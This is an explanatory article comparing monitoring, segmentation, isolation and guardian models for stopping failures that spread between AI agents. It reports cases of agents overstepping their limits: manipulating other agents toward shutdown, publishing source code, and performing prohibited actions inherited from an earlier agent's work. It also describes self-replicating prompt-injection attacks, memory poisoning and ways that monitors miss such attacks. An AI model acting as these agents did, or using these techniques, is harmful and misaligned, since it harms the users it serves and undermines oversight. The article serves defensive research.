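# Stopping failures from spreading between AI agents: monitoring, segmentation, isolation and guardian models compared

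## How failures spread between AI agents

An AI agent is a large language model (a neural network that continues text) that works in steps toward a task, using tools such as a shell, a web browser or a mailbox. The model only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, runs them and returns the results to the model as more text, repeating this cycle until the task ends. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into four parts: perception, which takes in web pages, documents and emails; the model, which interprets and plans; memory, which includes both the text currently in front of the model and a longer-lived store it can search; and action, meaning the tools.

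A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose outputs become inputs to one another. Companies build them for everyday tasks such as processing new hires, where one agent needs accounts from the IT department's agent and a payroll entry from the finance department's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They write for organisations that control all of their own agents, and warn that even there "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Testing each agent alone misses failures that occur when one agent's bad output becomes another's input. A failure that spreads this way is a cascade, and it can start with an attack or an innocent mistake.

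### Channels, and why a colleague's text can work as an order

A channel is any route by which one agent's output reaches another. There are four kinds:

- messages that agents send each other directly;
- shared memory, such as a store of notes that several agents search and add to;
- files, such as a code repository or a shared document;
- tool results, as when one agent creates a calendar entry and another agent's calendar tool later returns it.

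The communication graph shows which agents can influence which others, with agents as nodes and channels as arrows. A diagram of who messages whom will usually miss some of these channels. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments on agents whose system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) had induced misaligned goals. Some of the agents still passed those goals on through shared files when the dedicated memory interface was switched off.

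Text passed between agents can spread failures because a language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request, web pages and messages from other agents as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Labels can mark the source of each part, but they are also text in that sequence, and nothing forces the model to follow them. An attacker can therefore insert text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, regard prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems and doubt that anyone can fix it like an ordinary bug.

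Messages from other agents are harder to handle safely than web pages. An agent can follow a rule never to take orders from web pages. Ignoring every request from other agents would also be safe, but it would prevent them from delegating work, which is often the reason for having several agents.

### One cascade in a team of five

A hypothetical team of five AI agents prepares purchasing decisions. A reader opens suppliers' documents, a records agent looks up past orders, an analyst compares the offers, a writer drafts a recommendation and a mailer sends it to the manager. Each agent passes its output to the next, and all five can read and write a shared notes file.

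Suppose a supplier hides a sentence in a PDF (entry). The sentence is written to look like an instruction from the user, and it tells every agent that reads it to rank the supplier first and repeat the sentence. The agent that reads the PDF follows the sentence as if the user had written it (adoption), so its summary favours the supplier and contains the sentence. The records agent receives the summary as an ordinary message from another agent, follows the sentence too and passes it along, as do the agents further down the line (reuse). One of the agents also writes "preferred supplier" into the notes file, and the note is still there the next week, after the PDF is gone (persistence).

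Errors can also spread without an attack. For example, the PDF gives a delivery time of six weeks, but the reader summarises it as six days. The records agent adds the wrong figure to the order history. The analyst then calculates how much stock the company needs if deliveries arrive within days, and the writer recommends the supplier for its low storage costs without mentioning delivery. The figure also stays in the notes file for the next round. The error spreads without any instruction to copy it, because the agents routinely pass their results to each other. A filter that looks for injected instructions would miss it, since the wrong figure contains none.

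The writer's draft also shows why adoption is hard to measure. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without the claim in its context. The writer meets the second condition, but a text search would miss this because the words "six days" don't appear in the draft.

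Reid and colleagues expect that an agent will typically accept flawed input from another agent uncritically, whereas a human colleague might question a number that looks wrong. Xie and colleagues tested a similar case by planting a single plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agent teams. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in teams that had an explicit reviewer.

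That result needs a caveat because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which a model has the most reason to trust. In separate attack tests, they inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, and in nearly every setting it reached the final product in almost no runs (the highest rate was 46.7%). When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy, it reached the final product in 85 to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. Whether a claim spreads seems to depend heavily on how authoritative it looks to the next model, and a summary from the agent assigned to read the documents looks fairly authoritative.

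An attack can persist across sessions through an agent's memory files. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil and Sunku (2026) tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with four recent models in a synthetic workspace. Outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its own memory files. But hostile text already in those files could steer the current session and later ones, though success varied a good deal between systems and models.

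### Self-replicating text

The hostile sentence in the invented PDF has a real precedent. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) wrote injected text that told the agent reading it to reproduce the whole text in its output, so each agent that obeyed passed the same instruction to the next. The text could also assign different tasks to agents with different tools, so that one agent fetched private data and a later one, which could run code, sent it out.

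They tested this on simulated teams built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and others with roles such as strategist, summariser and editor refined the result. For comparison, they used an injected text that reached the second agent but did not copy itself beyond it. They also compared teams in which all agents shared the complete message history with teams in which each agent saw only part of what its predecessors had written.

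The self-replicating text succeeded about 20% less often when agents had only partial history. This was because a single agent that failed to pass it on broke the chain, whereas agents with the full history could still find the text there. The non-replicating text rarely got beyond two agents when history was partial, which is the paper's clearest evidence that replication matters. But in data theft with full history and more than three agents, the non-replicating text did better by 8.48% on average, probably because copying a long text accurately while doing a complicated job gave each agent more chances to fail.

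Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town whose residents chatted in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. In the smallest town, all 10 agents carried the infecting text after an average of 4.7 turns. Doubling the population to 20 raised that to only 6.3. Each agent recalled just three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a language model assigned. The text included a line designed to raise this score, which increased GPT-4o's average score from 1.94 to the maximum of 10. Without the line, the infection died out after three turns.

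Their defence, LLM tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiving model can distinguish another agent's output from the user's request. Alone it cut attack success by only 5%, because a model can still follow instructions in text labelled as another agent's. A second technique, marking, inserts a special symbol throughout agent-written text to set it apart. It stopped every attack until the researchers adapted the attack to it, after which 76% got through. Marking and tagging together stopped all the attacks, and tagging combined with an explicit warning never to alter the user's instructions let 3% through. The researchers wrote all of these attacks by hand, and they cite work in which automatically generated attack text gets past defences of this type. The result for marking and tagging together therefore covers only a fixed set of attacks on two models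 that are now old.

Later work has mostly shown such text spreading in more settings. *AgentWorm* (2026) moved from simulated teams to a widely used agent platform, with a 63% success rate across five models. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), every user has a separate assistant with a private memory, and the assistants never message each other. The hostile text spreads only through files that people ask their assistants to read and write, so a communication graph of one company's agents would not show its path.

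### Agents left to interact

Prompt Infection needed an attacker with a carefully written text. Shapira and colleagues looked for failures that take less engineering. They gave six agents persistent memory, email accounts, shell access and shared channels on the chat service Discord. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The team then invited twenty AI researchers to interact with the agents for two weeks and try to break them.

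In one trial, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The pair designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. In an earlier trial, Flux mistook its own posts in the shared channel for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly diagnosed the mistake in the same channel but did nothing about it. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

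The case closest to a cascade began when a researcher got Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash's memory file linked to the document, which the researcher could still edit. He added "holidays" with special rules of conduct, and when reminded to check the constitution, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible way to control that agent too.

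Agreement between agents was also weak evidence. Two agents, Doug and Mira, received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the owner's Discord account, which was one of the accounts supposedly stolen. Each then treated the other's verdict as confirmation, although the second check added little because both relied on the assumption that the owner still controlled the Discord account.

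The same channels also carried useful information. Doug warned Mira that a researcher's file requests looked like social engineering, and Mira, which had already complied with them, adopted a stricter policy. In another test, an agent refused to broadcast a worm-like message to other agents in every disguise a researcher tried. Cutting every link would have stopped both the constitution and Doug's warning from spreading. The study cannot establish how often any of this happens, because Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, and humans initiated most of the agents' actions.

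### Four interventions

An operator can try to limit a cascade in four ways.

Monitoring means observing the system and raising an alarm when a failure appears to be spreading. A monitor does not control what passes between agents, so a person or another mechanism has to act on the alarm.

Segmentation removes or restricts links in the communication graph. In the purchasing team, it could stop the reader from writing to the shared notes file.

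Isolation limits what a single agent can read, write, run or reach, so that it does less harm if compromised. For instance, the mailer might be able to send mail only to the manager's address.

A guardian model is a separate model that evaluates other agents' messages or actions and can block or change them. It could block the reader's summary for containing an instruction the user never gave.

Monitors and guardian models are easy to confuse because the same language model with the same prompt can do either job. A guardian holds a message until it reaches a verdict, while a monitor lets the message through and sends its verdict to a log or a duty engineer. A guardian's false alarms stop legitimate work instead of just wasting somebody's time, but a monitor may notice the hostile PDF only after the mailer has sent the recommendation.

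Segmentation limits the connections between agents, while isolation limits what a single agent can reach. Both are often called "sandboxing". Shapira and colleagues isolated their agents by giving each its own virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the others. But they also put several agents on the same Discord server, so the link to the constitution could pass from one machine to another without breaching either machine's isolation. An agent can also be well segmented but badly isolated, for example if it has no contact with other agents but holds the company's master password. Removing an agent's access to a folder that other agents write to is both segmentation and isolation, because it cuts a connection between agents and reduces what the agent can reach.

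### Measuring the outcome

Researchers judge these interventions with a few measures. Coverage is the share of agents that have adopted the false claim or hostile instruction at a given time. If three of the five agents in the purchasing team rely on the wrong delivery date, coverage is 60%. The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the attack reaches its goal, which usually means that the final product contains the false claim or the harmful action took place. An attack can succeed even when coverage is low. If only the writer adopts the claim, coverage is 20%, but the manager still gets a corrupted recommendation.

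The false-positive rate of a detector or guardian is the share of harmless cases it flags. Even a 2% rate produces 200 false alarms a day in a system that exchanges 10,000 harmless messages daily. Safe completion is the share of runs that end with a usable, uncontaminated result.

Safe completion has to be reported alongside the attack success rate, because a defence can lower the attack success rate by stopping the agents' work. Suppose, as an invented example, that the purchasing team handles 100 tasks, each with hostile text in one of the documents. Without any defence, 70 recommendations are corrupted and 30 are clean. The operator then installs a guardian that blocks every message containing a request. The attack success rate falls from 70% to 5%, but the agents hand work to each other by making requests, so 90 of the tasks stall with no recommendation. Only 5 tasks end in a clean recommendation,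 which means safe completion has fallen from 30% to 5%.

Xie and colleagues got a very similar result in their tests. They adapted AGrail, a guardrail that checks each message between agents as a whole, and ran it on the framework LangGraph against false claims presented as company policy. The final product was free of infection in 90.0% of runs, but it was both uninfected and usable in 0.0%. Averaged over three frameworks and three types of attack, AGrail kept 79% of runs free of infection, and 11% were completed safely. Xie and colleagues used AGrail as a baseline to compare with their own defence, so a version tuned by its developers might well do better.

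## A model of spread and what each intervention changes in it

Coverage and attack success rate measure how far a failure spread, but an operator choosing between interventions also needs to know why it spread that far. To help explain this, Xie and colleagues adapted a model from epidemiology, replacing people who catch an infection with agents that adopt a false claim from each other's messages. The model is simple enough to work through by hand and gives a first estimate of how strong an intervention has to be.

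### One round of messages

The model follows a single false claim through a team that works in rounds. Each agent has an adoption probability, the chance that it currently relies on the claim. The average of these probabilities is the team's coverage. Two constants determine how they change:

- β (beta), the transmission probability, is the chance that one agent's output, if it contains the claim, leads a particular reader to adopt it in the next round.
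- δ (delta), the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent drops the claim during a round because it forgot it, corrected itself or checked an outside source.

The rest of the model comes from the communication graph, which Xie and colleagues write as a table, A, with a 1 where one agent reads from another and a 0 otherwise.

In each round, an agent that holds the claim keeps it with probability 1 − δ. An agent that doesn't hold it faces one attempt from every colleague it reads, and the model treats these attempts as independent. Suppose β is 0.37 and four colleagues all repeat the claim. The reader resists each one with probability 0.63, so it resists all four with probability 0.63⁴, or about 16%. It therefore adopts the claim with probability of about 84%.

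Independence is a doubtful assumption for language models. If four agents built on the same model repeat the same sentence, an agent reading it that rejects it once may well reject it every time. Repetition could also make the claim more convincing than four independent attempts would. The spread model includes neither effect.

While only a few agents hold the claim, their attempts rarely overlap, and the number of new adopters is roughly β added up over all the links that lead away from them. Coverage then grows in the early rounds if

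β × ρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the communication graph.

### The spectral radius

The spectral radius of a table is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If every agent starts with the number 1, and in each round its number is replaced with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads, the spectral radius is the factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run.

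In a mesh of five agents, each agent reads the other four. If every agent starts with a value of 1, each one adds up four 1s and gets 4, then adds up four 4s in the next round and gets 16. The spectral radius is 4 because each agent's value is multiplied by 4 every round.

In a star, a manager exchanges messages with four workers who don't read each other. If every agent starts at 1, the manager's number rises to 4 in the first round because it adds up the workers' numbers, while each worker copies the manager's 1. In the second round, the workers copy the manager's 4, and the manager's number stays at 4. The numbers quadruple every two rounds, which averages to doubling each round, so the radius is 2.

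In a one-way chain, the first agent reads no other agent, so its number drops to 0. The second agent copies that 0 in the next round, and after five rounds every number is 0. A chain of any length therefore has a radius of 0. The radius measures how strongly a graph feeds a claim back into itself, and a chain has no loops.

### A mesh of five agents

To estimate the two constants, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in one of five agents, let the team exchange messages for five rounds, and counted the agents whose output contained the exact codeword. They ran 20 trials for each layout. For the mesh, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025.

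The product of β and the radius is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above 0.025. A single agent with the claim passes it to 1.48 others on average in the first round, which raises expected coverage from 20% to 49%. The full equation gives 78%, 92%, 96% and 97% for the next four rounds. The measured final coverage was 98%.

Monitoring followed by cleanup would raise δ, but in this equation recovery alone cannot stop early growth in the mesh, because δ is a probability and cannot reach 1.48. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round, each would already have passed it to 1.48 others on average.

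A guardian model would lower β by blocking messages. To reach the threshold, β has to fall to 0.025 ÷ 4, or about 0.006, so the guardian must stop over 98% of the transmissions that would otherwise succeed. This share is so high because the agents almost never recover by themselves. If cleanup raised δ to 0.5, blocking 66% would be enough.

Segmentation would change A. Suppose the operator splits the team into unconnected groups of three and two. The radius is 2 in the larger group and 1 in the smaller, which gives products of 0.74 and 0.37. Both are still far above 0.025, so the claim keeps spreading within the group where it started. But it can't reach the other group, which limits coverage to 60% of the team if the claim starts in the larger group and 40% if it starts in the smaller. If every agent is equally likely to be affected first, the average ceiling is 52%.

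The split also brings the product below 1, so recovery could in principle stop the growth. For this to happen in the group of three, agents would have to drop the claim at a rate of more than 74% per round.

### Where the threshold misleads

The threshold fails most clearly for the chain. In the same codeword experiment, measured coverage in the five-agent chain was 92%, but the inequality predicts no growth because the chain's radius is 0, which makes the product of β and the radius 0 for any β.

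The inequality concerns whether a small infection would keep multiplying over many rounds. In a chain, an infection can reach every agent in one pass without multiplying. The fitted β for the chain was 0.92. Even if each link had only one chance to pass the codeword on, the expected share of agents reached would be (1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴) ÷ 5, or 85%. For an operator whose last agent sends the email, that share matters far more than the radius.

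Overlooked channels cause a related problem, because they can make the radius look smaller than it is. The purchasing team's messages form a chain with a radius of 0, but its shared notes file makes the real graph a mesh with a radius of 4.

A team can also be above the threshold and suffer little harm if its work ends before the claim spreads far. In one AutoGen mesh, a filtering layer that Xie and colleagues placed between the agents cut the fitted β from 0.26 to 0.05. Fitted recovery was zero, so the system stayed above the threshold. Final coverage still fell from 76% to between 8% and 17%, depending on how strictly the layer checked claims.

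A more awkward problem is that β seems to depend on how the agents are connected as well as on the agents themselves. The codeword experiment gave a β of 0.92 for the chain, 0.67 for the star and 0.37 for the mesh. One plausible reason is that agents repeat more of a message when it is the only one they receive than when it is one of four.

If so, cutting links could raise β on the links that remain. If β in the group of three rose to the chain's 0.92, the product would be 1.84, higher than the unsplit team's 1.48. The ceiling on coverage would still hold, but the claim would reach it faster. Xie and colleagues did not fit a split team, so how much this matters is unknown.

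The good fit in the mesh is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitting procedure adjusts two constants to a curve with only four predicted points, and copying a meaningless codeword is different from relying on a false claim. When Xie and colleagues fitted the same equation to logs of their actual attacks, the typical error was about 17 percentage points across six frameworks, compared with about 4 in the codeword mesh. They describe the threshold as a theoretical heuristic and warn against treating it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

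### Splitting transmission into factors

The constant β combines several things that an operator controls separately, such as whether a message arrives and whether the reader believes it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, separates them. He is concerned with instructions that spread to many agents and lie dormant until a later message activates them. To estimate how many new agents one compromised agent (a carrier) will compromise before someone removes it, he multiplies five factors:

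contact rate × active lifetime × delivery × success × persistence

The result covers the whole time a carrier is active, so the threshold is 1. Early spread sustains itself if each carrier compromises more than one other agent on average.

| Factor | What it measures | Matsuoka's control | Matching intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact rate | How often the carrier's output could reach another agent | Isolating messaging | Segmentation |
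| Active lifetime | How long the carrier keeps spreading | Detection and revoking credentials | Monitoring, if someone acts on the alarm |
| Delivery | The chance that the hostile content arrives | Quarantining carriers | Guardian model that blocks messages, or quarantine |
| Success | The chance that the content takes effect on arrival | Robust parsing, and treating incoming content as data that cannot run | Guardian model that rewrites messages, or isolation from tools that run code |
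| Persistence | The chance that the compromise lasts | Startup files the agent cannot change | Isolation |

In an invented example, a carrier contacts two agents a day for five days. Its messages arrive with probability 0.9, take effect with probability 0.5 and leave a lasting change with probability 0.4. Multiplying these five factors gives 1.8, so the compromise spreads. If monitoring leads someone to shut the carrier down after two days, the product falls to 0.72. A guardian that blocks half of the messages brings it to 0.9. Reducing every factor by 30% would bring it to 0.3, so several mediocre controls together can reduce spread more than one fairly good control.

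That arithmetic holds only if the controls fail independently. If the guardian runs on the same model as the agents it protects, the half of the hostile messages it blocks may be mostly ones those agents would have rejected anyway. In that case, delivery falls by half, but the success rate among the messages that still arrive nearly doubles, so the product of the two barely changes.

A failure can still spread when the product is below 1. With one type of agent and a product of R, a single carrier leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) compromised agents, counting the carrier. That is two agents for R = 0.5 and ten for R = 0.9, which is twice the size of the purchasing team. A small team can therefore lose every agent even if a defence keeps spread below the threshold.

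The product also does not include damage. Isolation can lower persistence, but much of its value comes from preventing a compromised agent from taking harmful actions, such as deleting files or emailing customers. An intervention can reduce damage without much effect on spread. In *AgentWorm*, restricting shell commands stopped the harmful payloads but hardly slowed the spread.

### Loops between groups

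When there are several types of agent, each pair of types has its own product. These products form a matrix, whose spectral radius replaces the single number. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented values for two groups: networked agents that write messages and shared files, and more isolated agents that still read some of what the networked agents produce.

On average, a networked carrier compromises 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones, while an isolated carrier compromises 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. Early spread sustains itself because the spectral radius, which accounts for spread between the groups as well as within them, is 1.092. A networked agent can compromise an isolated one, whose output then compromises another networked agent. An operator who tested the groups separately would miss this loop and expect spread to die out in both, since each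 within-group average is below 1.

Matsuoka lowers all four values at once and gets a radius of 0.381. In his example, it would also be enough to cut one direction, so that the networked agents read nothing from the isolated ones. That removes the loop and lowers the radius to 0.75. This supports using one-way links between groups, although a one-way link still carries a claim forward, as in the chain.

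No version of this table covers a compromise that reaches every agent from the same outside source. For example, if a company installs the same poisoned add-on in all of its agents, they can all be compromised without infecting one another. Matsuoka treats such events as separate from agent-to-agent spread. Segmentation does little against them because the add-on arrives through a software update rather than through links between agents.

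### How fast cleanup has to be

AgentWorm projects spread among 40,000 agents on one platform, and its projection can be used to quantify the effect of cleanup. In each cycle, every infected agent meets k others and infects each with probability a, the measured attack success rate. An operator then finds and cleans some share of the infected agents, which become vulnerable again.

By the end of a cycle, one infected agent has become 1 + ka infected agents. If cleanup removes a share γ (gamma) of them, (1 − γ)(1 + ka) remain. The outbreak shrinks only if this is below 1, so the share cleaned per cycle must exceed

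ka ÷ (1 + ka)

AgentWorm states its rates as logarithms, but the condition that follows from them is the same. Its measured success rates ran from 40% for the most resistant of five models to 84% for the most compliant, with 63% overall. The required cleanup shares are:

| Contacts per cycle | Success rate 40% | Success rate 63% | Success rate 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 39% | 46% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% | 63% |
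| 5 | 67% | 76% | 81% |

The published projections agree with the table. At an overall success rate of 63% and 50% cleanup per cycle, the outbreak dies out with one contact per cycle and persists with two or more. With five contacts, 50% cleanup leaves between 37% and 58% of the agents infected indefinitely, depending on the model, and 5% cleanup leaves at least 95% infected.

The table also shows how the interventions can substitute for each other. Segmentation moves an operator up a column, and a guardian that blocks some of the attacks moves them left along a row. Monitoring then has to achieve whatever share is still required. For example, if a monitor catches 80% of infected agents in each cycle and staff clean 90% of those in time, 72% of infected agents are cleaned in time. That is enough for the most resistant model with five contacts, but not at the overall attack success rate.

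These results seem to contradict those for the mesh, where no amount of recovery was enough, because the models time recovery differently. In Xie and colleagues' equation, an agent always has one full round to pass the claim on before it can recover. The AgentWorm equations also let cleanup reach agents infected in the same cycle, some before they have infected anyone. With that timing, stopping the spread in the mesh would require a cleanup share of 60% per round.

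In practice, how fast cleanup happens relative to the agents' messages matters at least as much as how thorough it is. A human team that cleans up every hour will not keep up with agents that answer each other within seconds.

The projection assumes that every agent makes five contacts per cycle. The researchers expect slower spread in real use, because busy channels dilute a hostile message and people may notice it. But the cleanup formula counts only agents as carriers, so the true cleanup requirement is higher if any infected files stay in circulation.

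### Susceptibility after exposure

All of these equations separate starting a failure from catching one from another agent. That distinction would matter little if agents that behave well alone also resisted bad input from others. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. The group, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, wanted to explain how about 700 OpenAI agents came to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

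The RogueHandoff-20 benchmark contains 20 simulated work situations, such as a software release or a medical message. In each one, the agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that performs a prohibited action and a fourth that resolves the problem safely. Every agent faces each situation in three forms: an ordinary task, a direct request for the prohibited action, and a work history in which an earlier agent has investigated and is about to perform the prohibited action. In the third form, the only new instruction is "Continue".

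Wu and colleagues produced these histories with a version of Qwen-27B modified to rarely refuse. A protected log recorded whether the tested agent then carried out the action itself, so harmful talk alone didn't count.

Across four models tested in the standard format, agents did harm in 0 to 5% of ordinary tasks and 40 to 95% of tasks with an inherited history. Harm was also 5 to 45 percentage points more frequent with the inherited history than with the direct request. An agent may therefore refuse a direct request but still complete the same action when it looks like work in progress.

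The samples are small. Each agent faced each situation once per condition, so a rate of 5% means one harmful run. Even with no harmful runs in 20, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

It is also unclear how well the 40 to 95% range estimates β. An unfinished action in an agent's own work history is probably more persuasive than a message from another agent, so the range may be too high for ordinary conversation. But it could also be too low, because the log missed agents that accepted the unsafe plan and only passed it on, which also contributes to a cascade.

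Wu and colleagues define their own threshold using the number of times an affected session hands its work to others before someone or something stops it, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the unsafe plan. If their benchmark rates held for real handoffs, containing the spread would require each affected session to reach fewer than 2.5 recipients at an adoption rate of 40%, with the limit falling to barely more than one at 95%. They caution that a test with a single handoff can't establish this threshold, because the number of contacts and the speed of recovery have to be measured in a running system.

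Their model also shows why preventing the first failure is not enough in a large population. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong spontaneously at each decision, 10,000 independent decisions have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. How far a failure then spreads depends on contact, adoption and recovery, which a lower rate of first failures does not change.

The number of contacts can be hard to determine, even for the people who run the agents. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups for testing agents in parallel, where each agent is meant to work alone. In one, the Docker version of mini-SWE-agent, each agent ran in its own container, but the containers shared a network by default. The researchers started a small service in one container and read its contents from another. They supplied the address themselves, so the test shows that a path existed but not whether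 an agent would find it. Disabling the receiving container's network closed the path. Another tool, Harbor, gave each session a separate network, and a similar attempt failed.

A graph of the intended communication in the first setup would have no links and a radius of 0, but the network allows the agents to connect in a mesh.

### Uneven spread

The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* record who infected whom, which makes it possible to check these assumptions against many infections in a row. The largest runs had 30 assistants, three poisoned files at the start and up to 60 time steps. The researchers ran three such groups with each of four models, for 12 runs in total.

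An assistant infected early in a run infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. To bring that average down to 1, a guardian would have to block between 23% and 52% of transmissions. The same calculation for the mesh gave over 98%. No single required blocking rate fits all systems, because agents in the mesh read everything in every round, while these assistants read a file only when their users asked them to. A population of 30 runs short of uninfected assistants fairly quickly, so the measured averages may be too low for a larger population.

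The researchers also measured contact and susceptibility separately. When an uninfected assistant read a file, the file carried the hostile content in 18 to 55% of cases, depending on the model. When it did, the assistant adopted the attacker's goal in 69 to 100% of cases. Contact with infected files therefore limited the spread more than susceptibility did.

Because the factors are multiplied, halving either adoption or encounters has the same effect. But adoption is already close to its maximum, while encounters could rise several times over if infected files became more common or people had their assistants read more widely.

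With exposure limited in this way, infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, whereas the simple models predict that early growth accelerates. Anyone who had applied a β fitted to a fast-moving team would have expected a much more sudden outbreak.

The models also assume that every agent has the same chance of spreading a claim, which fits the large runs poorly. In those runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions.

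Chance explains part of that imbalance. Most infected assistants caught the attack from another assistant, so each infected about 0.9 others on average over a whole run. If all of them had been equally infectious, about 41% would have infected no others by chance, and the fifth with the most transmissions would have caused about 53% of the total. The rest of the imbalance points to real differences between assistants, and the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run.

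Blocking everything from the most prolific fifth of assistants would cut an average of 2.1 to about 0.65. An operator couldn't fully achieve this, because some of those assistants can be identified only in hindsight. But the operator can see in ordinary file logs, before any attack, how many readers each assistant has, and that number is a reasonable guide to where to put a strict, resource-intensive check first.

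Files can also cause many infections. In one run, a single file written at step 5 kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. It led to 22 of that run's 30 infections, counting the assistants that its readers went on to infect. Resetting an assistant's memory did not end an outbreak while such files remained, because the next one could infect the assistant again. So the active lifetime in Matsuoka's product is the lifetime of the file, which can keep infecting readers long after someone has cleaned the assistant that wrote it.

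## Monitoring a system for spreading failures

Staff can clean infected agents only after learning which ones are infected. How well a monitor identifies them depends largely on how much of the system's records it examines at once.

### What a monitor can observe

A message filter scores each message separately for signs of an injected instruction. In the purchasing team, it might flag the reader's summary for repeating the supplier's hidden sentence, but it would probably pass the summary that changed six weeks to six days. A related technique measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. This can expose garbled attack text but not a fluent false statement.

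A judge model is a general-purpose language model that reads a stretch of conversation and decides whether something has gone wrong. If the stretch includes both the PDF and the summary, the judge can detect that weeks in the PDF became days in the summary. If it covers only the latest five turns, it may no longer include the PDF. Giving the judge the whole trace (the complete record of a run) avoids this problem, but the trace is complete only after the mailer has sent the recommendation.

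A monitor can also track the pattern of influence between agents and mostly ignore what they write. Graph detectors such as G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and GUARDIAN look for agents whose behaviour doesn't fit the pattern of communication around them. This can reveal a failure even when each message looks harmless on its own. But it may miss an accidental error such as a wrong delivery time, which passes between the same agents in the same order as the right one would.

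A monitor that covers the whole system can also catch drift that separate monitors miss. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a company where each group of agents has its own monitor. The technical agents start passing slightly more cases to senior staff, but their monitor raises no alarm because the rise is only 1.3 standard deviations and the threshold is 2.0. If three groups drifted that far in the same week, the combined deviation would be about 2.25 (1.3 × √3, assuming the groups normally vary independently), and a monitor covering all three would raise an alarm.

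Such a monitor still needs a baseline for normal cooperation. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists distinguishing coordination anomalies from task specialisation as a challenge. For example, the mailer is the only agent in the purchasing team that sends email, so it behaves differently from the other agents even when nothing is wrong.

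### How CASPIAN measures influence

In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that tracks the pattern of influence across several channels at once. It processes a run turn by turn and covers messages, shared memory, tool use and what they call execution, meaning the number of tokens an agent uses, how long it takes, and whether it finishes or reports an error.

For each pair of agents and each channel, CASPIAN turns the sender's activity and the reader's behaviour into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. It also keeps a running average of the reader's past behaviour in that channel. From this average it predicts what the reader would do next anyway, and subtracts the prediction from what the reader actually does. The influence score measures how strongly the remainder depends on the sender's activity:

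influence of i on j = I(sender i now ; reader j now | reader j's past)

Here I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another when a third is already known. The score rises when the writer's choice changes along with the analyst's figures. If the writer recommends the cheapest supplier every week, another such recommendation provides little evidence about the analyst's influence.

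Venkatesh and colleagues call this causal influence, but they define it in terms of prediction. Two agents that read the same poisoned web page one turn apart could appear to influence each other without exchanging a message. Subtracting each reader's history reduces such errors but can't rule them out.

CASPIAN then adds up the channels in one table, with a row for each sender and a column for each reader. To stop busy agents from dominating, it divides each entry by the square root of the product of the sender's total outgoing influence and the reader's total incoming influence.

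### From influence to an alarm

The alarm depends on the table's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂. Singular values measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up a table. If every sender affects the readers in the same proportions, a single pattern describes the whole table and λ₂ is 0. If two equally strong streams of influence run side by side, λ₁ and λ₂ are equal. CASPIAN tracks the gap between them, relative to the larger one:

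gap = 1 − λ₂ ÷ λ₁

CASPIAN goes on alert when the sum of the two values grows, λ₁ grows and the gap shrinks. In an invented example, λ₁ rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and λ₂ from 0.20 to 0.45. The sum grows from 1.00 to 1.35 and the gap shrinks from 0.75 to 0.50, so CASPIAN goes on alert. The idea is that a burst of ordinary teamwork raises overall influence without shrinking the gap for long.

CASPIAN turns an alert into an alarm at once if the team contains a route on which even the weakest link is fairly strong, and either the ratio of the two values has changed abruptly or influence is spread over several channels. Otherwise it waits for a number of turns equal to 1 divided by the gap, rounded up, which is two turns for a gap of 0.5 and ten for a gap of 0.1. It then raises the alarm if the alert was active in at least half of those turns and the ratio changed abruptly or influence spread across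 channels at least once.

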